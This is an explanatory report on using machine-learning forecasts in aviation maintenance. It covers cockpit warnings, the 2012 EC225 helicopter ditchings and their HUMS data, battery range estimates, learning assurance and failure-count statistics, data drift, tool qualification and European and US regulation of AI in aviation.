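The main argument for showing a forecast in flight is that the crew can still act on it. With two hours' notice of a gearbox failure, pilots could turn back, stay close to airports or reduce power, whereas without warning they may have only the options on the emergency checklist.

Forecasts could also affect which flights an aircraft is assigned. Ürgen and Altınel (2026, *Predictive Maintenance*) built a simulator that lets military flight commanders see how a demanding mission might shorten an engine's life. It starts with a neural network's estimate of remaining useful life for one of 100 simulated C-MAPSS engines. The commander chooses a stress multiplier between 0.8 and 1.5, and the simulator calculates a new estimate.

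| Simulated engine | Stress multiplier | Original estimate (flights) | New estimate (flights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.95 | 90.9 | 103.3 |
| 11 | 1.05 | 96.9 | 85.7 |
| 67 | 1.45 | 121.6 | 48.0 |

The network's root-mean-square error was 13.28 flights, which is larger than the changes for engines 4 and 11. Some of the error may affect both estimates equally, so the comparison could still be useful, but a commander should not treat 86 flights as a safe allowance. The new estimates also depend on a wear formula that Ürgen and Altınel added to the network but did not check against engines that had flown such missions.

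The display could also be misleading. For engine 67, it turned every sensor red and showed a warning of severe stress, although 48 flights was above the 30-flight threshold at which the program calls for maintenance. Pilots who associate red with an urgent problem might abandon a mission that the program would allow. Ürgen and Altınel did not test the simulator with pilots or commanders, and leave its use on board the aircraft to future work.

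In a test on 100 engines, the network identified 24 of the 25 that were within 30 flights of failure and wrongly flagged 2 of the other 75. A working fleet would have a far smaller share of engines this close to failure, so a much larger share of the alerts would be false. A false alert on the ground leads to an unnecessary inspection, but one in flight could cause a diversion or worse.

A forecast would also distract pilots from their other tasks, and they could rarely check it, because they cannot open a gearbox in flight. If the checklist contained no action for "80 hours left", they would have to improvise a response or call maintenance control, which would already have the forecast.

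How much pilots decide for themselves depends largely on whether the forecast appears as a continuous indication or a warning. A continuous indication, such as a fuel gauge, is always visible, and the pilots decide when to look at it and what the value means for the flight. A warning appears only when a value crosses a limit, and engineers have normally decided in advance what the crew should do about it.

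A continuous display of bearing life would probably distract pilots. Noise in the readings might move the estimate from 80 hours to 65 and back to 77 during one flight, and the pilots would have nothing useful to do in response. A warning could ignore those changes, but its designers would have to choose the limit that triggers it, establish how much time remains after that point, and write a procedure that makes sense even if some warnings are false.

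### What the EC225 crews could not see

Two helicopter accidents in 2012 are an unusually good test of these arguments, because the monitoring had recorded signs of the failure before each helicopter's last takeoff. On 10 May, an EC225 registered G-REDW ditched in the North Sea east of Aberdeen. On 22 October, G-CHCN ditched southwest of Shetland. Everyone survived without serious injuries.

In each helicopter, a fatigue crack had grown all the way around a shaft in the main gearbox until the shaft broke and could no longer drive either oil pump. HUMS measured vibration where the shaft's gear meshed with another, using an indicator called MOD-45. As the crack grew, the shaft became less rigid and the indicator rose. Sleight points out that HUMS was intended to detect slower kinds of wear, not to warn of this failure.

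| | G-REDW | G-CHCN |
|---|---|---|
| First amber reading before oil pressure was lost | 4.62 flying hours | 4.75 flying hours |
| First red reading | No red limit existed yet | 3.63 flying hours |
| Did engineers see the high readings before the last flight? | Yes | No |

Nobody could read the indicator in flight. HUMS wrote its data to a memory card when the crew shut the helicopter down, and a computer on the ground then calculated the indicator from that data.

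G-REDW's engineers found the first amber alert the evening before the accident. They followed the maintenance manual, replaced a washer on the vibration sensor and released the helicopter. After the next morning's first flight, they found amber alerts on MOD-45 and on a second indicator, for the oil pump drives. They checked a chip detector, which was clean, and a HUMS specialist looked at 36 related indicators. Three were rising slightly but had not crossed their limits.

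The manual allowed the helicopter to fly under close monitoring for 10 hours. The operator sent a report to the manufacturer, Eurocopter, but the helicopter ditched before the HUMS specialist could speak to anyone there. Eurocopter later told investigators that it would have advised completing the 10 hours before deciding whether to look inside the gearbox. The time from the first alert to the failure was less than half that.

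G-CHCN's operator normally downloaded the helicopter's data once a day. After the first accident, it started checking the data after every return to base, but it went back to daily checks when Eurocopter limited the precaution to shafts with certain serial numbers, which did not include G-CHCN's. On the morning of 22 October, MOD-45 crossed its amber limit and then its red one during a round trip from Aberdeen. Nobody transferred the data from the card to the ground computer before the next flight. A red alert would have required maintenance before the helicopter flew again.

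A cockpit warning during that morning's trip could have alerted G-CHCN's crew more than three hours before the shaft broke, but a download between flights would also have been early enough. For G-REDW, a cockpit warning might only have sent the crew back to engineers who already knew about the alert and had instructions to let the helicopter fly. Both operators needed earlier access to the alert and a better response to it.

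The strongest case for putting this warning in the cockpit is that a flight can last longer than the time allowed between data reviews. EASA's later rule of three reviews per warning period would require a review about every 92 minutes for a warning of 4.62 hours. G-CHCN was flying to a drilling rig 226 nautical miles away, about 97 minutes at its cruising speed of 140 knots. Even if engineers at Aberdeen reviewed the data after every return, they could not do so often enough.

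### The warning that made both crews ditch

The accidents are also strong evidence against adding cockpit warnings carelessly. If the EC225's gearbox lost oil pressure, the crew could turn on an emergency system that sprayed glycol and water into it to keep it running for 30 minutes. Both crews did so, but a warning light soon indicated that the system had failed, and the checklist required them to land or ditch immediately.

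The emergency system was working, but the wiring did not match the pressure switches, so the light would come on every time a crew used the system. Sleight concluded that both helicopters should have been able to reach the nearest airport. G-REDW was about 34 nautical miles from Aberdeen when it lost oil pressure, roughly 25 minutes at the 80 knots its commander chose.

Eurocopter had tested the parts of the emergency system separately during certification, but never the complete system. Both operators had also run a routine check in the weeks before the first accident and found no fault, but the check bypassed the pressure switches and so could not reveal the problem. Any proposal to put a learned forecast on the flight deck should include a test of the whole path from sensor to display, because the warning can be wrong even when the model is accurate.

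G-REDW's crew also faced several warnings and captions almost at once while flying in cloud. The co-pilot waited for the commander's attention and confirmation before carrying out the checklist, and radio calls interrupted them. The crew took 1 minute 50 seconds to switch on the emergency lubrication, compared with 29 seconds on G-CHCN. Another number with no checklist action would not have helped them then.

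### The light that Eurocopter added

Eurocopter added a cockpit warning for the helicopters' return to service. The UK CAA had stopped their commercial flights over hostile seas after the second accident, and lifted its restrictions in July 2013 on condition that operators made certain changes. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2013-0138R1* (2013) required EC225s with working vibration monitoring to have the new MOD-45 system by 31 August. AIN's *Eurocopter EC225 interim fix approved redesigned shaft* (2013) describes the system's purpose as warning the crew early enough for a safe return to base.

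The new software calculated MOD-45 during the flight and showed its status on a control panel. A separate "HUMS" light on the instrument panel came on if MOD-45 crossed its limit, if a reading was invalid, if there had been no reading for 30 minutes, or if data from HUMS stopped arriving. Pilots therefore did not have to take missing or invalid data as a sign that the shaft was healthy.

The warning indicated that the shaft was probably already cracked, and the forecast of its remaining life was in the procedure rather than on the display. In a letter copied in the online forum thread *North Sea heli ditching*, Eurocopter anticipated that crews could fly for two hours after the warning, subject to the authorities' approval. G-CHCN's shaft lasted 3.63 hours after its first red reading, so a two-hour allowance would have left a margin of about an hour and a half. Besides the evidence from the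 two accidents, Eurocopter had tested seven shafts on a rig and one in flight, and found that the indicator crossed the red limit when the crack was about 100 millimetres long.

EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2014-0078R1* (2014) required engineers to inspect the shaft with ultrasound after such a warning, before the next flight. It also sets out a software upgrade for the monitor.

The 2013 directive also shows how much an inoperative monitor can limit an aircraft. An EC225 without working vibration monitoring had three options:

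- It could stay within 10 minutes of a place to make an emergency landing on the ground, at the recommended climb speed. At 80 knots, that is only about 13 nautical miles.
- It could fly farther out with engine torque limited to 70% in level flight at 60 knots or more, if engineers inspected the shaft with ultrasound at least every 11.5 flying hours.
- It could fly farther out at normal power with an ultrasound inspection at least every 8 flying hours.

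The longer interval at reduced power supports one argument for telling pilots about damage, which is that they can sometimes slow it. But in this case, engineers had worked out the power limit beforehand and put it on a placard in front of the pilots, so the crew did not have to decide how to treat a cracked shaft while flying.

Airbus Helicopters, formerly Eurocopter, later designed a new shaft that EASA said ruled out this mechanical failure. The new shaft was incompatible with the MOD-45 monitor, so operators who fitted the shaft had to remove the monitor.

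### A battery that has to last the flight

Battery-powered aircraft are different because the forecast concerns the flight in progress. An engine bearing with 80 hours left will almost certainly outlast a one-hour flight, but a battery's charge may not. The crew needs to know whether the remaining charge is enough to reach the destination and land with a reserve.

Suppose an electric aircraft has an estimated 60 kilowatt-hours of usable energy left. It uses 2 kilowatt-hours a minute in cruise, needs 6 for landing and must keep 10 in reserve. That leaves 44, or 22 minutes of cruise, which is enough to reach an airport 20 minutes away. If the battery is cold or worn and has 10% less usable energy than estimated, only 38 kilowatt-hours remain for cruise. The aircraft can then cruise for 19 minutes before using its reserve, so it may have to land somewhere closer.

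These figures are invented, but they show why the pilot needs more than a single estimate. "22 minutes" would favour continuing, while "between 19 and 25 minutes" would be a reason to consider a closer airport. The display's designers should also not assume that the spread is symmetrical, since it was not in Sankararaman and Goebel's battery example.

A vertical landing makes the forecast even harder. Hovering takes a lot of power, and a nearly empty battery may not be able to supply it even if some energy remains. The display would have to account for the power needed at the end of the flight as well as the total energy.

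Most of the objections to showing bearing life in flight are weaker for a forecast of battery charge at landing. The pilot can act on the forecast, such as by flying more slowly or choosing another landing site, and those choices quickly change it. A continuous indication therefore makes sense, with a separate warning when the safe options are running out. Engineers can also check the forecast after every flight by comparing the predicted charge at landing with the measured charge, while they can rarely check a bearing forecast this way.

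Maintenance staff still need a longer-term forecast for the same battery, since it holds less energy as it ages and eventually needs replacing. An error in that forecast could also affect the pilot's display. If a model underestimates the battery's ageing, staff may postpone a capacity test. A display that relies on the old capacity will then show too much flying time on every trip until someone tests the battery.

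## Assuring a learned model that sets maintenance timing

An airline that postpones an inspection because of a model's estimate needs evidence that such estimates are good enough. With ordinary software, much of that evidence comes from checking that the program does what its engineers specified. A learned model also contains a relation fitted to past data, which nobody can confirm by reading the code.

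### Correct code and wrong estimates

Conventional software assurance starts from written requirements, such as that the ground computer must alert the analyst when the debris count in an engine's oil exceeds 80 particles an hour. An engineer can trace that requirement to the lines of code that make the comparison, and from there to tests with counts of 79, 80 and 81. Reviewers also work backwards from the code to check that every line serves a requirement. If everything matches, the program does what the engineers intended. Bearing specialists decide separately, from tests and physics, whether 80 is the right limit.

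A neural network that estimates bearing life might consist of a few hundred lines of code and a million numbers set by training. Engineers can test that the code multiplies and adds correctly, but they can't trace any of the million numbers to a requirement, because nobody wrote requirements for individual numbers. If all the training engines flew in cool climates, the network might estimate twice the true bearing life for engines flown in a desert, even though every line of code works as specified.

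EASA's 2026 conference paper acknowledges this limit and adds that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it. An early EASA paper, quoted in Aviation Today (2021), had already proposed "learning assurance", which shifts much of the effort to the data and the training. EASA saw the main difficulty as guaranteeing that a model trained on a sample would perform adequately on operational data it had never processed. In a consultation on machine-learning systems, the UK CAA similarly judged the existing certification specifications for small aeroplanes inadequate for such systems.

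Learned models still need the conventional checks, because a program that swaps the left and right engines' readings will give useless estimates however well the model was trained.

### Learning assurance for one bearing model

In this invented example, an airline has a model that estimates how long an engine's main bearing will last. After each flight, the model receives the debris count, two vibration measures and the oil temperature. The airline wants to use it to postpone chip-detector checks, which technicians now do every 100 hours. The steps for assuring the model follow EASA's approach.

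The developers begin by stating the intended function precisely enough to test. They could say that the model estimates the flying hours until the debris count reaches 80 an hour, and gives a lower bound set so that no more than 1% of bearings will reach that count sooner. "Predict bearing failure" would be too vague. The planner uses the bound to set the next check, never more than 500 hours ahead. EASA suggests that authorities also ask what a system should not be used for. This model should not be used to decide whether an engine with unusual vibration may keep flying.

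Next comes the operational design domain, the range of conditions and inputs for which the developers design and test the model:

| Condition | Range for the bearing model |
|---|---|
| Engine and bearing | One engine type, two bearing part numbers |
| Debris sensor | One part number and software version |
| Oil | Two approved brands |
| Air temperature at takeoff | −20°C to 40°C |
| Flight length | 1 to 6 hours |
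| Missing data | No more than three flights in a row |

The model's inputs do not include the bearing's part number or the brand of oil, so the airline has to check those in its own records. When an engine is outside the domain, the program should return no estimate, and technicians should go back to checks every 100 hours.

A list of ranges can also make the training data look more complete than they are. If a tenth of flights are hot, a tenth are long and a tenth involve an engine close to overhaul, and the three are unrelated, only one flight in a thousand meets all three conditions. A set of 20,000 flights would contain about 20 of these, possibly all with the same engine. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, calls the domain a key part of the developer's argument, but notes that regulators give no guidelines on which tools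 and methods to use to meet EASA's objectives. Two developers could therefore define the domain for the same bearing quite differently.

The domain determines what data the developers need. They should set the data requirements before they see how well any model performs, because it's tempting to relax a requirement that the available records don't meet. For the bearing, they might require records from at least 30 engines in each climate and a workshop measurement for every bearing labelled as damaged.

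They also have to divide the data by engine, so that all of an engine's flights go either to training or to testing. If the model works from overlapping windows of 40 flights, neighbouring windows share 39 of them, so dividing the windows at random would put near-copies of the training data in the test set.

During training, the developers have to balance bias and variance, two kinds of error that EASA lists among the main challenges. A model that is too simple might predict about the same life for every worn bearing. One that is too flexible can memorise the training engines, and its estimates would be very different if the developers had trained it on a slightly different group. The developers compare versions on a separate set of engines, called a validation set, which excludes the test engines. Using test results to decide when to stop training, as one of the benchmark studies did, makes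 the final error look smaller than it is. Once the developers have chosen a version, they need to confirm that it gives the same estimates on the airline's computer as on their own.

The test then uses engines that played no part in training or selection. A model can do well on average and badly in one part of its domain, as Henry and colleagues' model did with fan faults, so developers should report the errors for hot routes, long flights and each bearing type separately. They should also test robustness, which is how much the estimate changes when the inputs change slightly. If adding 2% to one vibration reading cuts an estimate from 300 hours to 120, sensor noise could determine the maintenance date. EASA's MLEAP research project worked on practical methods for these problems, including how to judge whether data are complete and representative.

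After the airline starts using the model, staff continue to monitor it by storing every estimate and comparing it with what technicians and workshops later find. Suppose 100 bearings stay in service long enough to test the 1% bound, and four reach the debris limit before the bound. If the bound were right, four or more would do so only about 2% of the time. The airline would have good reason to go back to shorter intervals while it investigated.

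### How many failures a test needs

The requirement on missed failures is usually the hardest to test. The airline might want to show that, for at least 99% of failing bearings, the model calls for a check at least 20 flying hours before the failure.

If a model catches exactly 99% of failures, the chance that it catches n independent failures in a row is 0.99ⁿ. A perfect result is convincing only if a model that just fell short of the target would rarely achieve it. For 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%:

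0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The airline therefore needs 299 failures with none missed. For a target of 90%, it needs 29. A single miss raises the numbers considerably:

| Share of failures the model must catch | Failures needed if it misses none | Failures needed if it misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 10 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

Even a model that is better than the target will often fail this test. One that catches 99.5% of failures has about a 22% chance of catching 299 in a row, so its developers should plan to test it on more than 299 failures.

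The failures also have to be independent. The last 299 flights before one engine fails contain only one failure. Twenty bearings from one badly made batch may all fail in the same way, so a model that catches the first will probably catch the rest. The result applies only to failures like those in the sample. If all 299 bearings flaked and shed plenty of metal, the test provides no evidence about a crack that sheds little, like the one at Turøy.

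A model that flagged every engine after every flight would catch all 299 failures, so the airline also needs to test the model on healthy engines to measure false alerts. The same formula applies to this second test, but healthy engines, unlike failures, are plentiful.

Bearing failures are rare. If one occurred every 500,000 engine hours, an airline with 100 twin-engine aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would have 1.2 failures a year. It would need 24 years to collect 29 failures and about 250 years to collect 299. Twenty such airlines pooling their records would need about 15 months to collect 29, but more than 12 years to collect 299, and by then the manufacturer might well have changed the bearing's design.

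El Mir, King and colleagues (2023) point out in *Machine Learning Requirements for the Airworthiness of Structural Health Monitoring Systems* that airlines, manufacturers and workshops are often unwilling to pool their records, some because they fear helping competitors. The paper suggests federated learning, in which each company trains a shared model on its own computers without handing over its data. Companies could also validate a model jointly this way, which would help with rare events. El Mir and colleagues think federated learning is worth adopting only if the shared model outperforms one trained on a single company's data. The companies would also have to agree on what counts as a failure, or their combined failure count would mean little.

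Whether an airline needs 299 failures depends on which check the model would replace. In the earlier oil-debris example, a chip-detector check every 100 hours caught 60% of flaking bearings. Six failures with none missed would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the model catches at least that share. This test is much more achievable, and it's the right one if the only question is whether the model is as good as the old check. But a model that passes could still miss nearly 40% of failures.

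### How early removals hide failures

El Mir and colleagues argue that to benefit fully from predictive maintenance, airlines must be willing to remove serviceable parts because of a prediction. Each of those removals may prevent a failure that would have been recorded, so a useful model makes its successor harder to train by leaving it fewer failures to learn from.

Suppose ten bearings a year would fail in a large fleet. The model flags nine, which the airline replaces, and misses one, which fails. After five years, the airline has records of five failures and 45 early removals. An analyst could easily misuse these records when training the next model:

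- If the analyst keeps only the failures, the old model appears to have caught none of them, although it caught 90% of the bearings that would have failed. The new model would train only on the unusual cases that the old one missed.
- If the analyst labels the 45 removed bearings "healthy" because they never failed, the new model will associate rising debris with healthy bearings.
- If the analyst labels every flagged bearing "failed", any false alerts among them also become failures, and the new model will repeat the old one's mistakes.

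The methods for censored records avoid all three mistakes, but they work less well when the airline removed bearings because the model flagged them. The airline should at least record why it removed each bearing and which version of the model flagged it.

### Evidence without waiting for failures

When there are few failures to test a model against, developers can use several other kinds of evidence, and workshop findings are the most direct. If a workshop opens 45 flagged bearings and finds flaking in 40, 89% of those alerts pointed to real damage. This does not show how much longer the bearings would have lasted, or how many damaged bearings the model missed.

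To find missed damage, the workshop also has to open unflagged bearings, which it can do when engines come in for other reasons. If it opens 299 and finds no damage, the airline can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of unflagged bearings are damaged. This may still be weak evidence that the model detects damage. If only one bearing in a thousand is damaged at any time, a model that never flagged anything would have a 74% chance of the same result.

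Simulation can supply thousands of failures, including combinations of heat, load and age that no airline has recorded. It's a good way to find a model's faults, because one that fails on simple simulated bearings is unlikely to do better on real ones. Passing is less informative. If the simulator leaves out a type of crack, a perfect score provides no evidence that the model would detect it. The test is weaker still if the developers used the same simulator to produce the training data.

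Rig tests produce real failures, but only a few. Eurocopter's tests of the cockpit monitor for the EC225 helicopter covered eight shafts. Even if the monitor had detected a crack in every shaft and the eight results were independent, the formula would show with 95% confidence only that it detects at least 69% of such cracks.

Engineers understood why the crack raised the vibration indicator, which made the case for that monitor stronger than the number alone did. A physics-based model can strengthen the case for a learned one in the same way. It can justify extending results from light loads to heavier ones, and it can expose absurd estimates. For instance, a bearing does not heal, so an estimate of its remaining life that keeps rising without maintenance or a change in flying needs explaining. However, physics helps only with kinds of damage that engineers have thought of, and they had not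 thought of the kind of crack that occurred at Turøy.

An airline can also run the model alongside its existing inspections. Technicians keep checking the chip detectors every 100 hours, and analysts compare the findings with the model's estimates. The airline gives up no protection during the trial. It also gathers evidence faster, because analysts can test the model against every damaged bearing that technicians find, not only those that fail.

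During the trial, technicians who know that the model has flagged an engine may look harder at it and find damage they would otherwise have missed, which makes the model look better than it is. To avoid this, they could record their findings before seeing the model's estimate, as long as someone else can act on any alert too serious to wait. The trial also can't reveal damage that both the model and the inspection miss.

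If the results are good, the airline could ask its authority to lengthen the interval in stages, perhaps to 150 hours, then 250, then 500. This limits the harm from an error the trial did not reveal. It seems the best approach for an airline with few recorded failures, provided workshops keep opening some unflagged bearings at each stage.

### When the sensor, the route or the model changes

Evidence about a model applies to the conditions in which developers tested it. The earlier bearing has 80 hours left, and its debris count is 40 an hour and rises by 0.5 with every hour flown. If a technician fits a new type of sensor that misses a tenth of the particles, the count appears to be 36 and to rise by 0.45, so the estimate becomes 98 hours. The bearing's condition has not changed, but the planner may book the work 18 hours too late.

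Engineers call a change of this kind data drift. It appears in the readings, so software can detect it by comparing recent readings with the training data. If the whole fleet's debris counts drop by 10% in the month when new sensors arrive, an analyst should be suspicious. A move to hotter or dustier routes would also show in the data.

Other changes leave the readings within their usual ranges. A new supplier's bearings might shed the same amount of metal but fail sooner, so the model would overestimate their remaining life. Analysts could discover this only from workshop reports or failures, which may take years to accumulate. Reporting the new supplier is therefore safer than waiting for the monitoring to reveal a problem.

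| Change | Who is likely to know first | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| New sensor or sensor software | The technician or workshop that fits it | Readings shift although the bearing is the same |
| New route | The airline's schedule planners | Engines fly outside the model's design domain |
| New bearing or oil | The design approval holder or the airline's buyers | The same readings mean a different remaining life |
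| New model version | The software supplier | Maintenance dates move although no engine has changed |

Most of these people have no reason to think about the model. A buyer who orders a different approved oil may not know the model exists. The airline needs a procedure for reporting such changes to someone who knows the limits of the design domain. Its contract with the software supplier should require notice before an update. EASA lists drift and unexpected behaviour after deployment among the matters authorities should ask about.

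An update can make some predictions worse even when it improves the model on average. A new version might reduce the average error from 12 flights to 10 while making the estimates for one type of bearing 50% too long. Before switching, the airline can run both versions on every engine in service and examine each engine whose next check the new version would delay.

The developers also need to test the new version, ideally on failures they have not used before. If they keep trying new versions on the same 299 failures and choosing the best, they are fitting the model to the test. After several rounds, a perfect score means much less than the calculation would indicate. Fresh failures are scarce, which is a good reason to update the model rarely. A model that retrained itself after every flight would be worse, because nobody would have tested the version in use.

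### When a tool needs qualification

A forecasting program may need formal qualification, which in aviation means showing that people can rely on a tool for a particular task without checking every result. In a paper presented to Asia-Pacific aviation directors in September 2026, EASA proposed that AI-based tools used by approved organisations may not need qualification if people verify their outputs "fully and independently". Under the proposal, a tool does need qualification if safety depends on an output that nobody checks in this way, and the qualification becomes stricter as the risk increases.

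Whether the bearing model needs qualification depends on how the airline uses it. Suppose the airline uses it only to choose engines for extra inspections, and technicians still check every chip detector at 100 hours. If the model wrongly flags a bearing, the extra inspection should reveal the mistake. If it misses a damaged one, the scheduled check is as likely to find the damage as it was without the model. That check may not be full verification, because it catches only 60% of flaking bearings in the earlier example. But the airline isn't relying on the model to keep the engine safe, so the case for skipping qualification is good.

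Using the estimate to move the next check from 100 hours to 500, however, calls for qualification under EASA's principle. The airline then relies on the model for 400 hours without the check that could have verified its estimate. The check at 500 hours may show that the estimate was wrong, but only after the engine has flown the extra 400 hours.

An airline might try to avoid that conclusion by adding another check, but the obvious candidates are weak:

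- A planner could approve every estimate. The planner would have only the same debris counts and vibration readings, so the approval would not be independent.
- A second model could confirm the first. If both had trained on the same records, they could easily share an error.
- Technicians could inspect one engine in ten at 100 hours. This would be valuable evidence about the model as a whole, but it would leave 90% of the estimates unverified.

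A different kind of sensor would be more convincing if tests had shown that it detects the same damage in time. The airline could then argue for a lower level of qualification.

The airline could also restrict the model to bringing checks forward. If the authority had already approved checks every 500 hours without the model, a bad estimate could then never push the interval past 500 hours. The model would still affect cost and might add some safety, but the approved interval would not depend on it. Under the principle, a model that only advances inspections therefore needs much less assurance than one that postpones them.

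EASA's paper does not specify how many levels of qualification there should be or what evidence each would require. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by EASA representative Waller, shows AI-based tools as a separate strand of the agency's work for 2024 to 2027. For now, an airline has to agree the details of qualification with its authority.

### Binding rules and drafts

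Existing airworthiness rules, including those on longer inspection intervals, bind European airlines whether or not they use machine learning. Rules specific to AI in aviation are less developed, and most of the documents developers cite are drafts or guidance.

The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024, but it affects aviation indirectly. Article 108 amended the main aviation safety law, Regulation (EU) 2018/1139. When the European Commission writes detailed aviation rules about AI systems that are safety components, it must now take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. These include risk management, data quality, transparency and human oversight.

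The first version left out some of the Commission's rule-making powers. A later law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It added the same duty to seven more articles of the aviation law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* describes the addition as a technical correction that leaves aviation's existing authorities and approval processes in place.

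Article 108 binds the Commission when it makes rules, but it doesn't list tests for an airline to run on a bearing model. It also covers only safety components, and it's not obvious that a forecasting program on an airline's ground computer is one.

EASA is drafting the detailed rules and published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) schedules a decision on these general specifications for 2027.

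A second proposal will adapt the general specifications to particular areas of aviation, and is likely to matter more to maintenance staff. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the work, lists the continuing-airworthiness regulation among the laws to amend, and CAMOs and maintenance organisations among those affected. EASA planned to consult on this proposal in 2026 and finish in 2027, but the proposal had not appeared by September.

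EASA's concept paper describing learning assurance is guidance. EASA states in Issue 02 that the paper is not definitive, although the agency may refer to it in individual certification projects. Proposed Issue 03 also covers reinforcement learning, which Lee's maintenance planner uses. EASA's website still labelled Issue 03 "proposed" on 5 December 2026, almost four months after comments closed.

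A joint industry committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, a European standards body, has been working on a standard, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324, for developing aviation products that use machine learning. In March 2024, EASA described the standard as "under work" and expected to draw on it for ways to meet the agency's objectives. Publication alone does not make such a standard binding, but it becomes useful for approval when a regulator accepts it as a means of compliance.

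The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance is a plan, not a regulation. It distinguishes models that finish training before they enter service from models that keep learning in use, which are harder to assure because their behaviour can change after approval. An American airline that wants credit for a bearing model would still apply through the FAA's general process for health monitoring, which leads to specification D302. The airline would have to agree with the FAA on how many failures, workshop findings and trial results are enough.
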